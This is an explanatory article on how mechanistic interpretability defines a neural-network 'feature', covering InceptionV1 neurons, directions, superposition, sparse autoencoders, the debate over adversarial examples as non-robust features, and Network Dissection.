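# What counts as a feature inside a neural network: formal definitions

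## Neural networks, their activations and the word "feature"

A feature is, roughly, something about the input that a neural network detects, such as a curve in a photograph, a dog's head or the colour red. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network arrives at its output, give most of their explanations in terms of features. For example, one part of a network detects wheels, another detects windows, and a later part combines the two to detect cars. But the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Some researchers use the word for the wheel, and others for the part of the network that becomes active when a wheel is in view. They also disagree about which properties of the input, or which parts of the network, count as features.

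### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes new ones. Much of the classic work on features concerns one image classifier, InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced under the name GoogLeNet. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in the ImageNet image-recognition competition (Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate categories). It has 22 layers with adjustable numbers, called weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained the network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A set of seven such networks won the 2014 competition, with the right category missing from the top five guesses on only 6.67% of images. Newer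 networks do far better, but InceptionV1 remains useful because people have spent thousands of hours examining it neuron by neuron.

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and then applies a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative total with zero:

$$\text{activation} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

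Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 2, 1 and 3 give 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron's activation is 2. If the second input rises to 4, the total falls to −1 and the activation is 0. One neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. Training adjusts the weights only to make the network classify better. Nobody programs a neuron to detect curves or dogs, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out whether any neurons do.

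InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to different patches of the image. Its layer mixed3b has 480 neurons and applies them at 784 positions, in a grid of 28 by 28. The 480 activations at each position can be treated as a vector with 480 entries, or equally as a point in a 480-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. What these vectors represent changes with depth. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which charts a million activation vectors from InceptionV1, early layers such as mixed3b mostly represent textures and simple patterns. A middle layer, mixed4c, represents things that many image categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and by the last layers the representations line up closely with the categories themselves.

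Researchers can study combinations of the vector's entries as well as single entries. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set much of the field's vocabulary, defines a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results. If a layer has three neurons with activations (2, 0, 1), the value along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Directions are natural to study because every neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of this kind, so the next layer can pick up in one step whatever the network stores along a direction.

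### The property and the part that stands for it

"This layer has a curve feature" can mean that curves are among the things the layer detects, or that the layer contains a neuron (or a direction) whose activation goes up when a curve is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate these meanings using the terms "content" and "vehicle" from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is the outside condition it stands for, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment, and the vehicle is the part of the system that stands for that condition.

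Papers switch between these meanings of "feature", sometimes within a line or two. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a function that assigns one number to each input, then immediately identifies a network's features with directions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses the word only for a direction. Of the three papers, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates the meanings most clearly. It uses "feature" for a pattern in the data, such as curvature, "feature vector" for the corresponding direction, and "feature activation" for the amount of the pattern in a given input.

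Two cases from InceptionV1 are hard to describe without the distinction between vehicle and content. Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images that drive the neuron as high as possible, the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no quality that cats and cars have in common. Here one vehicle has several contents. In the second case, one content has a vehicle made of many neurons. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found no such neuron in the next layer, where the network instead spreads car detection over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Someone who counts features in these layers will get different totals depending on whether they count vehicles or contents.

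Williams and colleagues distinguish the question of what a network represents from the question of which neurons or directions represent it. A third question, which connects these two, is what makes a given vehicle stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have argued about this for decades in the case of animal and human minds.

The content of a feature is a property of the input, which can be defined exactly as a function, a rule that gives every possible input a value. The value may be 0 or 1 (such as 1 if a dog's head is present and 0 if not), a number on a scale, or several numbers that belong together. A candidate feature is any such function that someone proposes as a feature. One can write down a candidate without looking at a network, so saying that a particular network has the feature requires some further connection between the two. Most of the disagreement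 in the field is about what that connection must be. Some definitions of a feature specify it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. A structure that only predicts the concept therefore does not meet this definition.

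### How activations could hold features

A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a feature, and InceptionV1's use of ReLU gives some reason to expect to find one there. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes of the activation space before applying it would change the result. This distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in the space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as the one for cats and cars, are common and are called polysemantic neurons.

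The more general idea is that features correspond to directions. On this view the activation vector $a(x)$ that an input $x$ produces is a weighted sum:

$$a(x) \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_n(x)\,d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for one feature, each $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the input, and $b$ is a constant vector. If an image patch contains fur and a curve, the activation vector is approximately $b$ plus some amount of the fur direction and some amount of the curve direction. Only this last step, from features to activations, is linear. The functions $f_i$ can be as complicated as the layers below can compute, and detecting a dog's head requires a complicated one. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations fit this formula. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts fit the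 formula, from a weak version, in which some do, and they judge that the evidence supports the weak one.

The formula does not fix the number of terms in the sum. A space of 480 dimensions can hold at most 480 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses such directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately in tiny networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

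The pentagon shows how the scheme works and when it fails. Each of the five directions has length 1. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, readings along its two neighbours give 0.31, and readings along the remaining two give −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings. But if the first and third features are present together, each at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the second direction, which lies between them. The reading is then 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. The scheme therefore works well only where features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, as curves and dogs' heads are absent from most patches of most photographs. It would also explain polysemantic neurons, since with more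 directions than neurons each neuron must take part in several. It is less certain that this is the true explanation in large networks. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note a finding by Lecomte and others (2024) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If features lie along directions that match no neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list using the weighted sum above. Each unit in the list is called a latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total activity in the list, so the autoencoder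 learns to represent each vector with only a few active latents. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using 5 billion activation vectors and between two and eight latents per dimension. The autoencoders split one neuron that earlier researchers could not classify into latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and certain edge patterns. They split another neuron, for boundaries with fur on one side, into a latent for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

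A latent assigns a number to every input, so it is a candidate feature. It may also be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the autoencoder and not from the computation in the network under study. This is a real concern because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses, the same activations have more than one sparse decomposition. Gorton describes the InceptionV1 results as a very early report, based on examples and not on a systematic survey of the latents.

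A probe starts with a property that the researcher has already named. To find out whether a layer carries information about dogs' heads, the researcher collects images with and without them, records the layer's activations for each image, and trains a simple model, often a logistic regression, to classify the images using only those activations. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the layer's activation space. If the probe succeeds on images it was not trained on, the property is decodable from that layer. A probe can find only the properties someone thought to test for. An autoencoder needs no labels, but the researcher must then work out what each latent represents. Neither method alone shows that the network uses a direction found this way.

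### Current usage

These tools have multiplied the meanings of the word. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges interpretability researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference, list four things that "feature" currently refers to in mechanistic interpretability:

- individual neurons, the usual choice in early work;
- linear directions along which the reading varies systematically with some property;
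- dictionary elements, meaning the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, which they describe as the dominant usage today;
- circuit components, the nodes of a subnetwork that researchers have implicated as a cause of some behaviour.

All four are vehicles, and Joshi and colleagues observe that a researcher can change any of them inside the network. Their own definition, more minimal than any on the list, is that a feature is a subspace, meaning a flat region of the representation space spanned by one or more directions. Further evidence is needed to show whether the subspace means anything. They contrast these definitions with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field whose researchers assume that hidden factors in the world generated the data and ask under what conditions a method could recover those factors.

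The best-known attempt to define features by their content is in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define the term satisfactorily and set out three working definitions. In the first, a feature is any function of the input. In the second, it is the presence in the input of a concept that humans can understand. In the third, it is a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They wrote the paper with the third definition in mind and warned against settling on any definition too early.

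## A feature as any function of the input

The widest definition of a feature puts no condition on the function at all. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, such as all colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A feature is then any function $f$ from $X$, or from part of $X$, to one of these ranges:

$$f: X \to \{0,1\}, \qquad f: X \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad f: X \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

A binary feature is a function into $\{0,1\}$, such as whether a dog's head is present. A continuous feature gives each input a real number, such as how closely the centre of the image matches a particular curve. A vector-valued feature gives each input $d$ numbers that together describe one property, such as the direction in which a curve opens. This direction is an angle $\theta$, which can be written as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle, so a curve that opens to the right has the value $(1, 0)$ and one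 that opens upwards has $(0, 1)$.

An image with no curve has no such direction. To allow for this, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function that maps a subset of the inputs into $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$, and call the feature "active" on that subset. The direction feature is therefore active on images with a curve and undefined elsewhere. Their own example comes from language models, which read text in units called tokens. It is a function that maps each whole-number token to the number it stands for and is active on no other token. When they write a network's activations as a sum of features, they set every inactive feature to zero. For the direction of a curve, this value can't be mistaken for a direction, because (0, 0) is not on the circle. In the number example, however, the tokens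 "dog" and "0" both get the value 0, so one has to know where a feature is active as well as its value.

### Why the definition is too wide

Suppose the only inputs are twenty photographs. A binary feature assigns each photograph a 0 or a 1, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 binary features. A few of them match descriptions such as "contains a dog" or "taken outdoors". Nearly all the rest pick out arbitrary sets, such as photographs 2, 3, 11 and 17. For the 1.2 million photographs used to train InceptionV1, the number of binary features has more than 350,000 digits, and there are infinitely many real-valued features.

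If every function counts equally as a feature, shared features also can't explain why two images are alike. For any two of the photographs, exactly $2^{18}$ = 262,144 of the binary functions give a 1 to both, so a husky has as many features in common with a teapot as with another husky.

Elhage and colleagues object to the wide definition because "cat" and "car" are two features, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features. This distinction is hard to dispute, but the functions alone don't explain it. If $g$ = cat + car and $h$ = cat − car, then cat = $(g + h)/2$ and car = $(g - h)/2$, so someone who started from $g$ and $h$ could call "cat" the mixture. Networks also compute such functions. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Elhage and colleagues single out cat and car because they seem to be basic abstractions for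 reasoning about the data, and because the same features form reliably in different networks. Both reasons depend on facts about the data or the networks, not only on the function. Engels and colleagues also go on to restrict their definition, with a rule for when a feature reduces to simpler ones.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

An early way to narrow the definition was to ask which functions help predict the right label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and others imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

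Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. They consider a task with two classes, in which each input $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and they rescale every function so that its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution $D$ of inputs and labels. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when $f(x)$ and the label have the same sign, so the average measures how well they agree. Suppose the twenty photographs show ten dogs, labelled +1, and ten cats, labelled −1. A function whose values are all +1 or −1 has a mean of 0 only if it gives +1 to exactly ten photographs, and there are 184,756 such functions. One that gives +1 to eight dogs and two cats is right 16 times and wrong 4 times, so its usefulness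 is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6. Only 2,126 of these functions have a usefulness of at least 0.5.

The definition averages over the whole distribution rather than a sample, so it excludes functions that fit twenty photographs by luck. It still allows mixtures. If the data contain cats and dogs but no cars, "cat + car" has the same value as "cat" on every image, so it is equally useful.

The second definition concerns what happens under attack. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that an attacker may make to $x$, for example all changes below a certain size. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

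$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

The $\inf$ means that each input undergoes the most damaging permitted change. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered inputs but is no longer useful under these changes.

A function can be very useful and still fail this test. For example, suppose an artificial image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is $0.03y$ plus independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single pixel has a usefulness of only 0.03. Adding up all the pixels and dividing by 100 gives $3y$ plus noise of standard deviation 1, and after rescaling the usefulness is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the noise, they can shift the divided sum by 6 and reduce its usefulness to −0.95. A single measurement with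 an average of $3y$ and the same noise also has a usefulness of 0.95, but a change of 0.06 lowers it only to 0.93.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls a sum of many weak predictors an ensemble and builds one from real photographs of trucks and frogs. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid such sums, because it rewards using anything that predicts the label. A faint pattern across thousands of pixels is as useful as a cat's ears if it predicts "cat" equally well.

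### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features exist in real photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train a first network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Give every image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one, so that, for example, every dog gets the target "frog".
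3. Alter each image slightly until the first network assigns it to the target class, and make the target its new label.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels, then test it on ordinary, unaltered images with the correct labels.

For CIFAR-10 the alteration had a total length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that is less than 0.01 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees almost no difference from the original, so the new training set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. The second network nevertheless did far better on the test images than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10:

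| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the more demanding test. Under it, dog shapes always come with the label "frog", so everything a person can see in the image points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from the shapes would classify the dogs in the test as frogs and get almost nothing right. The second network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that non-robust features alone are enough to classify natural images fairly well.

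They also built a training set from which they tried to remove non-robust features. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, which means it had been trained on attacked images to resist attacks. For each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph in that network's last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the resistant one, the newly trained network had good accuracy but almost no resistance.

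### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019, *Distill* published several responses to this work, with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the second network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the alterations. This was partly true for random targets. A linear classifier using only ten robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so these features could account for a good part of the 63.3% in the table. The same method gave 6.81% for the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is much stronger evidence for non-robust features.

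Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar effect without altering any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network, trained only on these images with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong answers carry information about how the first network classifies, so the second network partly copies it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that copying takes place but argued that it supports their case. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with "frog", which will help it classify real frogs. On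 this account, copying works only because the first network relied on something that predicts labels in natural images.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that carry no such information. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and altered each image so that it fooled the target network while the other ten still classified it correctly. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment, shifting each label to the next class in the list. A second network trained on standard attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on the correct labels. One trained on the new attacks reached only 2.5% and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible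 shapes. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result, since they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Two criticisms of the definition itself are harder to answer. Nakkiran calls it "vacuous" because under it every data distribution has non-robust features. Given any robust feature $f$, one can define a new function that equals $f$ on every image that can occur in the data and has the opposite sign on slightly altered images, which do not occur. The new function is as useful as $f$ but completely non-robust. This is the same problem as before, that there are so many functions that one can always find one to fit the definition.

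Goh's criticism, also in *Two Examples*, is that the definition admits functions that mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. In the artificial example, the robust measurement has a usefulness of 0.95. Adding a function of pure noise that the attacker can shift by 6, then rescaling, gives a mixture with a usefulness of 0.67 on ordinary inputs and about −3.6 under attack. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such mixtures, but point out that the experiment with the fixed rule does not. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the result would learn nothing that helps on the test. The experiment is therefore stronger as evidence for useful, non-robust features than the definition is as a description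 of them.

### Are these patterns real features?

The experiments showed that photographs contain patterns that predict labels but that people do not notice. They did not settle whether these patterns are real features of dogs and frogs. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that researchers had considered only two answers, noise and signal. Noise is an accident of the training set and does not help on new data, while signal is a property of the thing one wants to track. Buckner added a third category, the artefact, which helps prediction but is partly a product of how the input was processed.

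A lens flare is an artefact in this sense. Its position in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but the flare was not in the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged, shimmering pattern spread across his field of view. Because he had these migraines nowhere else during his stay in the country, the pattern perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

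Buckner's artefacts arise from the network's own processing, not from a method of analysis such as a sparse autoencoder. A pattern could be an artefact in this sense, with no counterpart in actual frogs, and still be something the network computes and relies on.

Buckner does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those colours are real features of the plumage, so a pattern isn't an artefact just because people cannot see it. What counts as an artefact also depends on one's purpose. The director J.J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they are part of what the picture was meant to show.

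The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the underlying problem about induction. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Calling "grue" an artificial combination of green and blue doesn't solve the problem, because "green" can equally be defined from "grue" and the reverse combination, "bleen", just as "cat" can be defined from "cat + car" and "cat − car". W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that are useful for prediction, which gives some reason to trust them. Buckner points out that this defence is practical, so if a network finds properties that people cannot perceive but that predict better, the same argument favours the network's properties.

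To decide particular cases, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices in a network produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and asking whether acting on the pattern changes anything in the world. For example, medicine that removes the shimmering someone sees during a migraine doesn't change the forest they are looking at.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a test much like the comparison of methods. It objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only for networks trained on labelled images, and it counts a feature as truly useful only if it gives good representations under several different kinds of training. The researchers compared four kinds and concluded that non-robust features fail this test. A defender of Ilyas and colleagues can reply that this standard is stricter than theirs, because a pattern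 that only one kind of training picks up may still be present in the photographs and predict their labels.

It is also unclear how invisible these patterns are to people. Buckner cites experiments in which people looked at nonsense images that had fooled networks and guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would choose. The formula for robust usefulness uses $\Delta(x)$, a set of changes that the researcher chooses, and has no term for human perception. A different choice of $\Delta(x)$ makes different features robust.

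### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Since 2019 some researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the way networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, developed a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues. In superposition, feature directions overlap, which causes small errors when the network reads each feature. A negative bias can normally remove these errors, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose fifty features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the gibbon reading, but raising all fifty adds 0.5, which is enough to overcome a bias of −0.3. The attacker can do this at every layer. On this account, the attacker's change to the input looks like noise because it contains small amounts of many features whose only connection to gibbons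 is that their directions overlap with the gibbon direction.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that had to store 100 artificial features in 20 dimensions. They trained thirty networks on progressively sparser features, which increased superposition. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features that the networks stored per dimension.

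Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or measure the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They used the error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute measure, reasoning that more superposition makes activations harder to rebuild from a few latents. The error was lower for versions of the network with more adversarial training. Attacked images also activated more latents, and the strongest attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is therefore good for the small networks but indirect for ResNet18, and Gorton and Lewis say that other causes may contribute.

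*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) makes the same connection, using artificial models and public datasets. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) lists adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that researchers have proposed to explain by superposition.

If the proposal is right, the wrong-label experiment needs a different interpretation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the second network learned from combinations of individually useful parts that interfere with one another. This would explain the result without separate patterns that only networks can see. Their explanation is theoretical, and they did not repeat the experiment to test it.

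### Usefulness does not depend on the network

The formula for usefulness contains an input, a label and a function, but no network. With two equally common classes, the function that labels every image correctly has a usefulness of 1, even if no network has been trained on those images. Relabeling the photographs from "dog" and "cat" to "indoors" and "outdoors" changes the usefulness of almost every function, but it does not change a network already trained on them.

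So a useful function may be one that a given network never computes. Engstrom and colleagues make this point about their own results: the data may contain useful non-robust features that only certain kinds of network can learn. Even a network that could learn a feature may have no reason to. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a theory of how small two-layer networks learn, define a quantity called utility that takes this into account. It measures how well a neuron's output correlates with the part of the answer that the rest of the network still gets wrong:

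$$U = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(x) \cdot r(x)\,], \qquad r(x) = y(x) - \text{the network's current output}$$

This is the version for a single output. Suppose the shape of the ears and the shape of the nose each predict "cat" perfectly. Once the network has learned to use the ears, $r(x)$ is zero everywhere, so a neuron for the nose has no utility, even though its usefulness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues is still 1.

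Networks also compute functions that are not useful. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, some with the correct labels and some with randomly shuffled ones. They treated the main patterns of variation in the last layer's activations as features, and counted how many were needed to account for 95% of the network's output. The count did not distinguish the two groups. Nothing in an image can predict a shuffled label on new data, so the networks trained on shuffled labels had formed features that were useless for their task, but their outputs still depended on them. To find out which functions a particular network computes, one has to examine its activations and intervene on them.

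## Binary features: present or absent

The simplest candidate features are binary. Each is the indicator function of a set $S$ of inputs, such as the images that contain a dog's head. It equals 1 for inputs in $S$ and 0 for all others.

A neuron's activation isn't binary, because it can be 0, 0.3 or 12. Researchers turn it into a binary feature by choosing a threshold $t$ and counting the neuron as firing whenever its activation $a(x)$ is above $t$:

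$$\hat f_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a convolutional network, $a(x)$ can be the neuron's highest activation at any position in the image. A neuron then detects dogs' heads if, for some threshold $t$, it fires on nearly all the images in $S$ and on few others. The threshold discards the difference between weak and strong responses, which matters for properties that come in degrees.

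### A detector for dogs' heads

Olah and colleagues describe one neuron in InceptionV1 as a pose-invariant dog-head detector, meaning it responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing. About a hundred of the network's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so it has many neurons for parts of dogs. The image they generated to activate the dog-head neuron as strongly as possible had impossible geometry but still suggested dogs' heads, and the photographs that activated the neuron most confirmed this.

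They also traced how earlier layers build the detector. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Some neurons in these pathways respond to a head joined to a neck, and only if the head is on the correct side. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the last step both pathways excite the detector, so its output is roughly "facing left OR facing right". (Some parts of the head also influence it more directly, without passing through either pathway.)

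The network could have used a cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Such a detector would fire on almost the same ordinary photographs, because dogs' eyes and snouts are rarely out of place, but the two detectors would differ on pictures of scrambled dogs. So a neuron that agrees with a label on a large set of photographs may still be computing a different function, and tracing the circuit helps to find out which function it computes.

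### Precision and recall for rare features

Because most photographs contain no dog's head, a dog-head detector with low error rates can still be wrong in many of the cases where it fires. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a dog's head. If a neuron fires on 90 of these and on 99 (1%) of the other 9,900, fewer than half of its 189 firings are correct.

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are on dogs' heads, here 90/189, or 48%. Recall is the share of dogs' heads that make the neuron fire, here 90/100, or 90%. The neuron's overall accuracy is high despite its low precision. It classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 images correctly, but a function that outputs 0 for every image classifies 9,900 correctly.

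Moving the threshold trades one measure against the other, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Fires on dogs' heads (of 100) | Fires on other images (of 9,900) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 990 | 9% | 98% |
| Medium | 90 | 99 | 48% | 90% |
| High | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% |

Precision also depends on how common the property is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images showed dogs' heads, which is closer to the proportion in ImageNet, the neuron with the medium threshold would fire on 900 of them and on 90 others, so its precision would be 91%. The same neuron can therefore detect dogs' heads with high precision on ImageNet but low precision on a set with fewer dogs, such as someone's holiday photographs.

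Researchers often try to work out what a neuron detects by looking at the images that activate it most, which amounts to setting the threshold very high. This can reveal good precision at that threshold, but it doesn't show which dogs' heads fail to activate the neuron or what else activates it weakly.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for matches between neurons and labels. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them at the level of single pixels. Their method had four steps:

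1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Set the threshold so that the activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled image, and mark the region where the neuron fires.
4. Compare these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, across the whole collection.

The score for the comparison is the intersection over union, or IoU:

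$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the neuron fires and the concept is present}}{\text{area where the neuron fires, the concept is present, or both}}$$

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels and the neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels, a score of 0.04 corresponds to a precision of about 12% and a recall of about 6%. That precision is well above the 1% expected by chance, but the neuron is still very far from firing when, and only when, the concept is present. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks much the same.

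Raters also judged the labels for AlexNet, an older image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, they accepted the automatic label for 71% of the neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic figure was lower there because Broden had few labels for simple patterns. For example, the method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The method could find only concepts that were in Broden, and because it kept only the best label for each neuron, it could hide that a neuron responded to several things.

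In one experiment, they tested whether single neurons are special by replacing the 256 neurons of a layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The new directions carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, though other directions might do better still.

Network Dissection is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers now more often train a probe for a named property, or train a sparse autoencoder and test whether a verbal description predicts when a latent is active. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features because it shows little more than that the property is present in the activations. Tests of autoencoders can also mislead. The survey cites autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones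 on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### Pairs that differ in one concept

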